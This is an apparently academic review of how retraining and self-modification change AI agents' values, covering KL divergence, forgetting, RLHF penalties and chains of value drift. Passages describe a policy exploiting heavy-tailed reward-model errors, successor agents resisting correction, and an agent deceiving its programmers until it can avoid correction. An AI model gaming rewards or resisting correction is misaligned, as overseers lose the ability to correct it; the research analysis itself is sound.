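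Jensen–Shannon divergence is best understood as a measure of how easy the two agents are to tell apart. If a coin toss decides which agent acts, the divergence is the average information that one choice by that agent gives about the result of the toss. For u0 and u1 at temperature 0.1, this is 0.58 bits out of a possible 1. Zhou and colleagues note that the divergence also appears in GAIL, an imitation-learning method. Methods in this family train a learner against a reward that distinguishes its behaviour from an expert's.

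Two agents can be easy to tell apart even if each would lose little by letting the other choose for it. As the temperature falls, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between any two agents with different favourites approaches 0.69, whether the regret is 0.1 or 1. The symmetric distances between reward functions can't distinguish these regrets either.

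## Which divergence predicts what a retrained language model loses?

The link between reverse KL and the original agent's regret assumes that the original agent is soft-optimal for its own utility function, which may not be true of a real language model. We can still test whether the KL divergence between a model and its retrained version predicts what the retrained version has lost.

Most of the experiments measure forgetting, the loss of ability at other tasks when a model is trained on a new one, rather than changes in values.

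The experiments compare supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on supplied answers, with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. "On-policy" means that the training data come from the model's current policy.

### Forgetting and forward KL

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, retrained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, with many settings for each. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, and its reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. They then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with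 almost no loss elsewhere. Fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with a loss of old skills, which was steepest in mathematics.

To find out what determines the loss, they used a network small enough to retrain hundreds of times. It first learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. The new task was to name any digit with the same parity (even or odd) as the one pictured, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers to a picture of a 4. Many policies can therefore get a perfect score. The measure of forgetting was the drop in performance on clothing.

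When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL, KL(original || retrained), the results from both training methods fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network (R² = 0.96) and 71% in the language models, where they attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates. They measured the divergence on the new task, so in the small network, divergence on digits predicted how much worse the network became at classifying clothing. They don't know how this happens or whether it holds for the largest models.

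They also built an "oracle" training set for the small network. For each picture, they took the original network's own probabilities, removed the wrong answers, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and drew labels from the result. Fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself. Forgetting depended on the policy the network learned, regardless of the training method.

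### Rival predictors

The next table shows how well other measures predicted forgetting in the small network.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (largest change in the probability of any event) | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, best of three measures | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations, better of two measures | 0.55 |

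Both directions of KL were much better predictors than changes in the network's weights or activations. The gap between the two directions is only 0.03 and comes from one small network, so it is weak evidence that forward KL is the better predictor in general. The result is still plausible, because forward KL is large when a successor stops doing something the original often did.

The oracle experiment can't settle which direction of KL matters, because its labels keep both low. Suppose the original gives each of the five correct digits a probability of 0.18 and each of the five wrong ones 0.02. One successor spreads 99% of its probability evenly over the correct digits, and another puts 99% on the digit 0. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other digits. They are equally accurate, but the first has a forward KL of 0.14 and a reverse KL of 0.07, while the second has a forward KL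 of 3.65 and a reverse KL of 1.65.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the policy with the lowest reverse KL among those that always succeed. Their main empirical result, however, concerns forward KL, and they note that neural networks don't generally meet the theorem's conditions.

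The three-option example shows why this matters for regret. Suppose the original agent follows the soft-optimal policy π0 at a temperature of 0.1, and retraining rewards B and C equally but gives nothing for A. Under the theorem, the agent ends up with its old probabilities for B and C, rescaled to add up to 1, so it picks C about once in 8,000 choices and B the rest of the time. An agent fine-tuned on demonstrations that always show C would get the same reward.

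| Retrained policy | Reverse KL | Soft regret to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always B | 1.31 | 0.131 |
| Always C | 10.3 | 1.03 |

Because soft regret is the temperature times reverse KL, reinforcement learning here selects the successful policy with the least soft regret relative to the original. But this regret covers only the new task, so it doesn't include what the original would lose in other situations.

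Shenfeld and colleagues isolated the cause in a further experiment on the chemistry questions, which compared two on-policy methods with two that used fixed data. One method of each kind also trained on wrong answers, to make the model less likely to give them. Both on-policy methods produced smaller KL divergences and less forgetting, whether or not they used wrong answers.

### Fitting a target policy

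Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also find that on-policy data prevent forgetting, but they explain it by the direction of KL that each training method minimises. Like Chan and colleagues, they define the directions relative to a target, the policy that training aims for. They associate fine-tuning with forward KL, KL(target || policy), and reinforcement learning with reverse KL, KL(policy || target). At the start of training, when the policy is still the original, their forward KL is what we call reverse KL here, and vice versa. To avoid confusion, we can call the two methods target-first and policy-first fitting.

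They simulated both methods with policies that choose a number. The target has two peaks, an old one at −3 for existing knowledge and a new one at 3.5 for the new task. Their first policy was a single bell curve that started near the old peak. They stopped training when its overlap with the new peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, had risen by 0.9. By then its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 with target-first fitting and 0.70 with policy-first fitting. This matches the usual view that target-first fitting covers more of what was there before, though the difference is small.

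The order reversed when the policy had two peaks of its own, one near −3 and one at 0.5. Target-first fitting drew probability away from the old peak and reduced the overlap there by 0.12. Policy-first fitting moved the second peak to 3.5 and left the old peak largely intact. Chen and colleagues think real language models resemble this case because such models already have many kinds of behaviour.

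The comparison isn't entirely even, because target-first fitting used a learning rate 15 times higher than policy-first fitting. At the lower rate, it failed to reach the new peak. Policy-first fitting also began to forget when the new peak was further away.

Their results with real models are clearer. When Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer general-knowledge questions, fine-tuning raised its score by 11.1 points and lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere.

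### Does the relationship hold in other experiments?

Chen and colleagues also tested the link between forward KL and forgetting in two small language models, using three tasks and three training methods: reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and fine-tuning on those of a larger model. The correlation was 0.52. Reinforcement learning had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. Of the two fine-tuning methods, the one with the higher KL caused less forgetting in four of the six combinations.

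KL predicted losses even less well across tasks. For one of the models, reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles had a KL of 34.9 and lowered other scores by 0.9 points, while fine-tuning on general knowledge had a KL of 3.0 and lowered them by 14 points. Differences in answer length may explain part of this, because total KL grows with length.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained models on documents instead of tasks. They used two collections, one of invented news about changes in the world and one of biomedical text. For each model and collection, they correlated the average KL per token on the training data with the amount of forgetting. They don't specify the direction of the KL.

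| Model | Training text | Correlation with loss of instruction following | Correlation with loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The negative values mean that more KL went with less forgetting. But each of the eight correlations comes from only six training runs, and none is above about 0.81 or below −0.81, as it would have to be for significance at the 5% level. The biomedical text also caused less forgetting overall, so there was less to predict. The results are a reason to doubt that the relationship is general, but they don't refute it.

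Padmanabhan and colleagues found a better indicator of which abilities a model will lose. Fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that had improved most in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between a skill's gain in post-training and its later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Developers also use post-training to shape a model's conduct, so fine-tuning might damage its values in the same way, but this experiment measured only skills.

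It is not surprising that KL on the new task is an unreliable guide, since what limits the loss on an old task is how much behaviour changes on that task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

B · √(H · D / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the length of an answer in tokens and D is the mean KL per token on the old task. For answers of 200 tokens and a D of 0.0001, the limit is 10% of the range. The paper adds that a KL penalty calculated on new data can prevent forgetting only if the new data are similar enough to the old. Other researchers have already begun to build on the simpler relationship. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), for example, uses it as an assumption in a proof about forgetting.

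### The KL penalty in training from human feedback

Developers also use KL divergence to restrict how far a model moves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β · KL(policy || reference),

where the reference is usually the model as it was before this stage and β sets the strength of the penalty. With the reference as the original, this is reverse KL. It is convenient because developers can estimate it from answers that the model is already producing. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference times e^(reward/β).

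Suppose the reference policy is π0 from the three-option example, and a faulty reward model gives C a reward of 1 and the other options 0. The best policy then picks C 0.5% of the time with β = 0.2, 42% with β = 0.1, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.05. The penalty for always picking C is 10.3β, which depends on how rarely π0 picks C, not on how bad C is.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this kind of over-optimisation in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained policies on smaller reward models that imitated the large one. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the large model rose and then fell. The KL penalty worked much like stopping training early, and didn't measurably improve the large model's score at a given KL divergence.

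Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but less rare than an exponential tail would make them. Suppose one in a trillion of the original's answers is overrated by more than a million points. A policy could give such an answer one time in a thousand and otherwise behave like the original. Its average reward would rise by about 1,000 points or more, even if its answers were no better than the original's, but its reverse KL would be at most 0.001 × log(10¹²), or about 0.03. If the errors instead had an exponential tail, with a fraction e^(−t) of answers overrated by more than t points, the same strategy would gain only about 0.03 points.

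Kwa and his co-authors found that the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, so this was a warning about future reward models. A reward that can only be 0 or 1, like the one Chen and colleagues used, can't have a heavy tail, though a model might still find ways to get a 1 without doing the task. Chen and colleagues also trained with and without the KL penalty and found that it made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a penalty to fine-tuning, with mixed results. In one model trained on the news documents, the penalty saved nearly all the mathematical ability that fine-tuning alone had destroyed, but the model learned less of the news. In another, instruction following was slightly worse with the penalty than without it.

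### Expressed values before and after training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how models' answers to contested questions change during training. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Another language model classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and they defined drift as the change in the average probability of each stance.

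Fine-tuning changed these stances early and by a lot, even on data that wasn't meant to teach opinions. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was fine-tuned on real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on synthetic instructions instead made it more supportive by 0.15.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on people's preferences between answers and report little further drift. They suggest this is because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take the same stance. But some of the shifts they report are larger than "little" implies. For example, one method raised support on climate change by 0.27.

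Bhatia and colleagues next built a dataset in which the two answers took opposite sides. PPO, a reinforcement learning method with a reverse-KL penalty, still changed support on immigration by no more than 0.02 in their main example. A weaker penalty allowed more drift and a stronger one less, which is the most direct evidence here that the penalty can restrain a change in expressed values. DPO, which learns from the preferences without a separate reward model, moved the stances much further. They report that a smaller β kept DPO closer to the reference. In the objective from which DPO is derived, a smaller β has the opposite effect, so this result is hard to interpret.

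A method that preserves a model's values will also preserve bad ones. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They fine-tuned 11 copies of a model on different mixtures of the two groups' answers, so that some copies nearly always sided with one group. They then tried to make each copy neutral.

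A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture worked for all 11. With DPO, the copies kept more of their earlier opinion, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. With some sequences that included GRPO, an on-policy method, no mixture could make certain copies neutral. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO learns from differences in reward between the model's own answers, so it learns little when those answers nearly all agree. Training the agent with π0 to choose C would pose the same difficulty, because it would try C only about once in 30,000 attempts.

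Liu and colleagues also found that the stability of a model's opinions can't be inferred from the opinions themselves. They tried to change the answers of models that had ended up favouring Republican positions. One intervention had a flip rate of 0.02 in models that had favoured those positions since the first stage of training, and 0.10 in models that had started out neutral. The KL divergence between two such models on ordinary survey questions could be close to zero even though their opinions differ in stability.

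### Broad changes from narrow training

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour far outside that task. Models trained to write code with hidden security flaws have suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) tested whether developers could prevent this during training. They compared five kinds of defence, including a KL penalty for diverging from the original model, using four harmful datasets on code, law, medicine and security.

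Kaczér and colleagues found that the KL penalty was effective against broad misalignment, even though they calculated it only on the narrow training data. But it also kept the models from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may partly explain why it worked. It also interfered with harmless learning, and models did poorly on an artificial arithmetic task that required them to depart from their usual behaviour. Mixing in carefully chosen examples of good conduct gave better results overall. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding that misalignment spreads again after a small amount of training without the penalty.

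### What remains untested

None of these experiments compares forward and reverse KL as predictors of a change in values. Shenfeld and colleagues compared them as predictors of forgetting, while Bhatia and colleagues and Kaczér and colleagues varied or added a penalty without testing which direction of KL best predicts the resulting change. The experiments also don't measure regret. A shift of 0.38 towards neutral answers doesn't show how much the earlier model would have minded the change, or whether it had preferences of the kind a utility function describes.

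Researchers could test this directly by retraining one model in many ways and fitting utility functions to its choices before and after, as Mazeika and colleagues did for models at a single time. They could then calculate the loss according to each function and see which direction of KL predicts it, both on the new task and on questions about values. They would need some retrained models that had dropped common behaviour and others that had picked up rare behaviour, because the two directions differ most in those cases. If the models were close to soft-optimal, reverse KL should predict the loss according to the earlier function, and forward KL should predict the loss according to the later one.

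## What happens when small value changes follow one another?

An agent that can change its values once can usually change them again. Even if each change is only a small loss by the values the agent holds when it accepts it, a few such changes can add up to a nearly total loss by its original values.

### Regret along a chain

In the three-option example, the agent with u0 picks A. If it changes to u1, it picks B and loses 0.1 as measured by u0. If it then changes to u2, it picks C and loses 0.1 as measured by u1. These losses add up to 0.2, but C has a value of 0 under u0, so the full change from u0 to u2 loses 1 as measured by u0. Regret therefore breaks the triangle inequality.

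A third step, from u2 back to u0, causes a loss of 0.1 as measured by u2, and the agent chooses A again. In the reverse order, from u0 to u2 to u1 and back to u0, each step causes a loss of 1, because each successor picks the option that its predecessor rates worst.

Suppose someone pays the agent for each step in the direction that loses less utility, and all three utility functions add 0.15 for each payment. Every agent gains 0.05 by accepting.

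| Steps taken | Option | Total payments | Value to the original agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | C | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | A | 0.45 | 1.45 |

After two steps the original agent has 0.3 instead of 1, although neither agent misjudged its own gain. If we replace 0.9 with 0.99 in all three functions, payments of 0.02 are enough, and the original agent ends up with 0.04.

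The same thing can happen with much smaller steps than these, which arguably aren't small, since u1 ranks the original agent's favourite last. Suppose the agent moves from u0 to u2 in 100 steps, each of which shifts another hundredth of the weight from u0 to u2. It keeps picking A for the first 90 steps. At the 91st, C overtakes A and the agent switches, a loss of about 1% of its utility range as measured just before the step. The other 99 steps cause no loss by this measure, but the total loss measured by u0 is 1.

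The losses from each step don't add up to the total loss because the utility function used to measure them changes between steps. If u0 measured every step, the loss would be 0.1 from A to B and 0.9 from B to C, which add up to the correct total of 1. The symmetric distance from the earlier section, the largest value of u0 − u1 minus the smallest, also avoids the problem because it obeys the triangle inequality and no loss can exceed it. If the distances of all the steps add up to 0.05, the total loss measured by u0 is at most 5% of its range.

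### KL divergence along a chain

KL divergence has a similar problem, even though it doesn't use anyone's values to judge the change. For small shifts, it grows with the square of the shift. Suppose an agent sets a room's temperature, and its settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree. If the average moves by d degrees, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is d²/2 nats in either direction. A shift of 0.141 degrees gives 0.01 nats. Ten such shifts in the same direction move the average by 1.41 degrees, which gives 1 nat, ten times the sum of the divergences for the individual steps.

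If each shift is equally likely to go up or down, the shifts partly cancel, and the KL divergence from the start averages only 0.1 nats. Steady pressure in one direction, such as a reward that always favours warmer rooms, is therefore more concerning than random variation.

Dividing the same change into smaller steps makes the sum of the steps' reverse KLs more misleading. At a temperature of 0.1, the reverse KL from π0 to π1 is 3.15 nats. If the agent moves its utility function from u0 to u1 in ten equal steps, the reverse KLs of the steps add up to 0.50 nats. With 100 steps, they add up to about 0.05. For soft-optimal agents, the soft regrets of the agents along the way, each for its own step, total 0.05 with ten steps and 0.005 with 100, while the original agent's soft regret for the whole change is 0.315.

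The total can also grow faster than the square of the number of steps. Suppose an agent causes a disaster once in a million choices, and each update may have a reverse KL of up to 0.01 nats from the previous version. The first update can raise the probability of disaster to 0.16%, the second to 1% and the tenth to 36%. After the tenth update, the reverse KL from the original is about 4.4 nats.

### Measuring from the last version or from the first

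A limit measured from the last version restricts the size of each update but not the total change over many updates. In the disaster example, further updates could make the disaster certain. If the agent instead had to stay within 0.1 nats of the original version, the probability of disaster could never exceed about 1.2%, however many updates it made.

A limit measured from the first version allows larger single steps. The agent that sets the temperature could be 0.45 degrees above its original average and jump to 0.45 degrees below it in one update. Both policies are within about 0.1 nats of the original, but they are 0.4 nats from each other. Avoiding both sudden changes and long drifts would require one limit measured from the previous version and another measured from the first.

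If developers build each new model from the last one, the reference model for the KL penalty in training from human feedback stays fixed within a stage but changes between stages. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that researchers looking for cumulative harm must examine the intermediate versions as well as the final update. It adds that the evaluator may drift too. If developers revise it using outputs it selected earlier, they may reinforce its blind spots.

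A fixed evaluator can still allow drift if it measures the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers an agent that accepts an update only if the update lets it solve more tasks within a time limit. Each update can lose some slow but correct solutions and gain a smaller number of fast ones, so the measured score rises while the number of tasks the agent can solve falls. The proposed remedy is to test the agent occasionally with a longer time limit. It is an open question how fast the drift can grow if whatever proposes the updates adapts to the test schedule.

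### Gandhi and the pills

The best-known illustration of value drift is in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. But suppose the pill makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

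Gandhi might decide in advance that five pills are his limit. But when he decides about the sixth pill, he has already taken five and cares slightly less about pacifism. If each version of Gandhi accepts falling five points below his own level, he never stops.

Suppose every version of Gandhi considers a fall of n percentage points below his present level as bad as losing $(n²/10) million. Each version then sees one more pill as a loss equivalent to $0.1 million in exchange for a $1 million payment. For the original Gandhi, five pills are best, with a net gain of $2.5 million. Ten pills leave him no better off than none, and 100 pills give him a net loss equivalent to $900 million.

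Gandhi could avoid this by refusing even the first pill, but Alexander finds it odd to turn down what is nearly free money. He suggests that Gandhi instead commit to a fixed limit, for example by swearing an oath to take only five pills, or by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence because it relies on a Schelling point, here an arbitrary point that gains special importance as a dividing line.

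The commitment must bind someone who no longer wants it, because after taking five pills Gandhi would prefer a limit five pills higher. It also helps if the limit stands out. Alexander gives the example of someone who plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight but, at each stopping time, prefers to play for ten more minutes. If midnight is the only stopping time he can take seriously, he can see his choice as either stopping then or playing all night. A limit of ten past twelve would be harder to defend.

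A self-modifying agent could bind itself by giving someone else sole control over further changes to its utility function. It could also write the limit into its successor. For example, the agent with u0 could become an agent that has u1 and also dislikes any further change by more than 0.05. This successor would refuse the second payment of 0.15, but a larger payment might still persuade it.

### Why foresight matters

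If Gandhi knows that one pill will lead to all the others, he is choosing between none and 100, so he should refuse the first unless he can commit to stopping. The agent with u0 should do the same if it expects two offers, because its successor would accept the second and leave the original with 0.3. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents have this kind of foresight, which is why their Theorem 16 rules out such a chain.

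But foresight doesn't always lead to refusal. Suppose the agent expects exactly three offers, and that refusing one ends the series. An agent with u2 would accept the last offer. An agent with u1 can foresee that accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A, which it rates at 0, plus two payments, so it refuses and keeps B. This means the original agent can safely accept the first offer and end up with 1.05. With four offers, the same reasoning shows that an agent with u1 would accept the second, so the original should refuse the first. An agent that doesn't know how many offers will follow can't reason backwards from the last one.

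An agent with limited foresight may consider only the next step. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* describes an agent that does not foresee that changing one of its parameters will make its next version more willing to change that parameter further. Such an agent may correctly predict how its successor will act in the world but be wrong about how that successor will change itself.

Short-sighted agents can do better than agents with foresight. Given three offers, they would accept all of them and bring the original back to A with 0.45 in payments. This is better than the 1.05 that an agent with foresight achieves, but it depends on the offers stopping at the right time.

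### Agents that optimise imperfectly

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to Theorem 16 when the agent is slightly imperfect. It keeps Everitt and colleagues' model and assumptions, including utilities between 0 and 1 at each step, so the agent's total discounted utility is again at most 1/(1 − γ).

Their main result concerns an agent whose first choice, including the choice of its next policy, has an expected utility at most ε below the best possible. According to Theorem 7, the expected loss from step t onwards, valued at that step, is at most

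min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent can get at most 10, and the limits are:

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step onwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 6.1 |
| 45 or later | 10 |

The proof relies on discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ at step 1, so an agent that may lose up to ε now may lose much more later. Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to the limit by passing control through a series of policies, each of which selects the next. With the numbers above, these policies act perfectly for 44 steps and get no reward after that. Measured from the first step, the loss is only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error.

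Someone who really cared less about the future wouldn't mind this, but it is worrying if designers introduced discounting only to make planning manageable, as Tětek and colleagues think likely. Heavier discounting makes the possible decline faster.

Other imperfections don't get worse over time. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), whether or not it can modify itself. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. Errors in its beliefs or its discount factor don't compound either, because the agent never accepts a change that is worse by its own slightly mistaken standard.

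However, such a loss can be large from the beginning. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It will prefer full utility in only the first seven steps to full utility in only the steps after them. With the right discount factor, the option it prefers is worth 6.8 and the other is worth 93.2.

Theorem 7 describes a worst case. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would decline this much, and they assume that nobody can correct the agent. They also doubt that the agent would benefit from knowing about its own errors, because its reasoning about them would be subject to the same errors. The theorem is about the agent choosing its successors poorly, not about its goals gradually changing. But the later policies can behave as if they had quite different goals, so the effect may be the same for the original agent.

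### Changes that erode the ability to learn

In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025), the utility function stays the same and the agent changes how it learns. It chooses prediction rules from a set called a hypothesis class, and it can replace that class with another. The capacity of a class is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. A class with high capacity can fit almost any data, including noise, so a good fit is weak evidence that the agent will predict new cases well.

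Wang and colleagues assume that training and validation examples are drawn independently from one fixed source. They ask when some finite number of examples is enough for reliable learning, whatever that source is. They conclude that such a guarantee holds under self-modification if and only if the capacity the agent can reach has a finite limit.

An agent can easily exceed any limit on its capacity by following its utility function. Suppose the function rewards a good fit to existing data and adds a small bonus for capacity, and the agent can always find an edit that raises capacity by at least one without worsening the fit. Every such edit increases utility, so the agent keeps accepting them and eventually loses the guarantee. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen even though the utility function never changes.

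Under their proposed rule, Two-Gate, the agent accepts an edit only if it reduces error on the validation examples by more than a set margin and keeps the new hypothesis class within a fixed capacity limit. The margin is an allowance for sampling error plus a minimum improvement τ. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least τ. If τ is 0.02 and the true error starts at 0.30 and can't fall below 0.10, the agent can accept at most ten edits. In one of their experiments, an agent without the capacity limit had a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for an agent with it.

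Comparing each version with the previous one is safe here because true error is measured on the same scale at every step, so the improvements add up. But in a revised version, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Wang and colleagues note that limiting the capacity of each class separately doesn't limit the capacity of all of them together. For example, an agent that considered only one rule at a time would have a capacity of zero at every step, even though a long series of edits might take it through every possible rule. The revised rule therefore requires every class the agent adopts to fit inside a single larger class, fixed before the agent sees the validation data.

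The agent must also be unable to weaken the rule. Wang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the agent can't edit the rule, or if every permitted edit preserves the limit. Gandhi's oath has the same weakness if he can release himself from it.

These results concern worst cases, and large neural networks often predict well even though their capacity is far too high for such guarantees. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that one can't rely on this good performance through a long series of changes. They also analyse one kind of modification at a time, while a real agent might make several kinds at once.

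Losing the ability to learn matters for values because people correct an agent's goals partly by training it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) builds on this work and argues that human feedback has no effect on an agent that has made itself resistant to further updates. A chain of changes could therefore remove the means of correcting an agent's values without changing the values themselves.

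### When a fixed limit blocks improvement

The main objection to measuring from the first version is that it can cause a form of value lock-in by blocking good changes as well as bad ones. An agent might improve its values through many small revisions, each of which makes sense given the last, and a fixed limit would stop it partway.

In the three-option example, suppose the agent at temperature 0.1 must stay within 1 nat of π0, measured by reverse KL. It can then pick C at most 13.5% of the time. This limit prevents much of the harm if C is a disaster. But KL divergence depends only on the policies' probabilities, not on whether C is a good choice, so the same limit applies if the designers installed u0 by mistake and C is the right choice. In that case, the agent can't choose well more than 13.5% of the time, no matter how much evidence it gathers.

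Moving the reference point occasionally, after someone has reviewed the changes so far, helps only if the reviewers can reject those changes. If they always approve, the reference point still follows the agent's values, only more slowly. For the agent that sets the temperature, a limit of 0.1 nats that is renewed ten times allows eleven full shifts in the same direction, which together give 12.1 nats. If the reviewers judge by the agent's latest values, they may also approve changes that the original agent would have had good reason to reject.

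Wang and colleagues let their capacity limit rise as the agent collects more data, so that it can keep improving without exceeding what its evidence supports. There is no equally clear way to do this for values. More data can show that a prediction rule works, but if agents with u0 and u1 agree about all the facts, more observations of A, B and C won't show whether u0 or u1 is right.

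## When is a self-modification acceptable, given two different losses?

An agent that wants to accept some changes and refuse others needs a rule that takes values into account, which a limit on KL divergence doesn't do. The two regrets are natural inputs to such a rule. Regret to the original agent is what that agent gives up by making the change. Regret to the successor is what the successor would lose if someone changed it back, so it indicates how strongly the successor would resist.

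### The cost of making a change and of undoing it

The table gives one change from u0 for each combination of small and large regret.

| New utilities of A, B and C | Successor picks | Regret to the original | Regret to the successor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1, 0 | B | 0.1 | 0.1 | Cheap to make, cheap to undo |
| 0, 1, 0.9 (u1) | B | 0.1 | 1 | Cheap to make, costly to undo |
| 0.9, 0, 1 (u2) | C | 1 | 0.1 | Costly to make, cheap to undo |
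| 0, 0.9, 1 | C | 1 | 1 | Costly to make, costly to undo |

The original agent would lose only 0.1 by changing to u1, but the successor would sacrifice up to its whole utility range to avoid changing back. It would prefer C, which it rates at 0.9, to the return of u0, which would lead to A. If designers tried to restore u0 and the successor could stop them only by bringing about C, the original agent would lose 1 instead of 0.1.

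This resistance applies only to going back. The agent with u1 would give up just 0.1 to avoid switching to u2, so a further change may be easy even when the previous one is hard to undo.

The size of the regret indicates how much the successor would give up to resist. Even a successor with a regret of 0.1 would resist if it had to give up less than that to do so. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent would still have a reason to resist if it knew what its programmers intended, and that it might deceive them, for example by behaving as they wish until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

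Some changes to a utility function cause the original agent no loss. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) calls a successor's function materially different if it leads to actions that no longer maximise the original function. In the paper's simulations, an agent that makes cars avoided material changes but was indifferent to other changes.

### Value and ability

Suppose the original agent is clumsy. It tries to bring about A but succeeds only 70% of the time, and otherwise C happens, so its expected utility by u0 is 0.7. A faultless successor with u1 would bring about B, worth 0.9 by u0, while one with u0 would bring about A, worth 1.

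Becoming the faultless agent with u1 is thus 0.2 better than staying the same and 0.1 worse than becoming the faultless agent with u0. The net gain of 0.2 is 0.3 from better ability minus 0.1 from different values. By its own standard, the agent should accept the offer if the only alternative is staying clumsy, but refuse if it can get the ability without the new values.

The order of offers matters too. A clumsy agent would accept u1, but would refuse it after becoming faultless. If a clumsy agent expects to become faultless with u0 later, it can accept u1 now and lose 0.1 at every step from then on, or wait and lose 0.3 at each step until it becomes faultless. Waiting is better if it takes less than a third of the agent's total time.

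Clumsiness also reduces the loss from undoing the change. The clumsy original is worth 0.27 by u1, because it produces C 30% of the time. The successor would therefore lose 0.73 by going back, instead of 1.

### Four acceptance rules

An agent could use any of these rules:

- **Original gain:** accept if the change raises expected utility by u0.
- **Mutual gain:** accept only if the change raises expected utility by both the old function and the new one.
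- **Minimax regret:** choose the option whose larger regret, by either function, is smallest.
- **Credence:** weight each function by the probability that its values are right, and accept if the weighted expected utility rises.

They give these verdicts, where c is the probability that the new values are right:

| Rule | Faultless u0 to u1 | Faultless u0 to u2 | Clumsy u0 to faultless u1 |
|---|---|---|---|
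| Original gain | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Mutual gain | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Minimax regret | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Credence | Accept if c > 1/11 | Accept if c > 10/11 | Accept |

An agent that judges self-modifications by original gain treats u0 as right and staying unchanged as the relevant alternative. If the designers installed u0 by mistake, a faultless agent using this rule would resist correction, as realistic agents do. A clumsy agent using it would accept u1 even when it could have become faultless while keeping u0.

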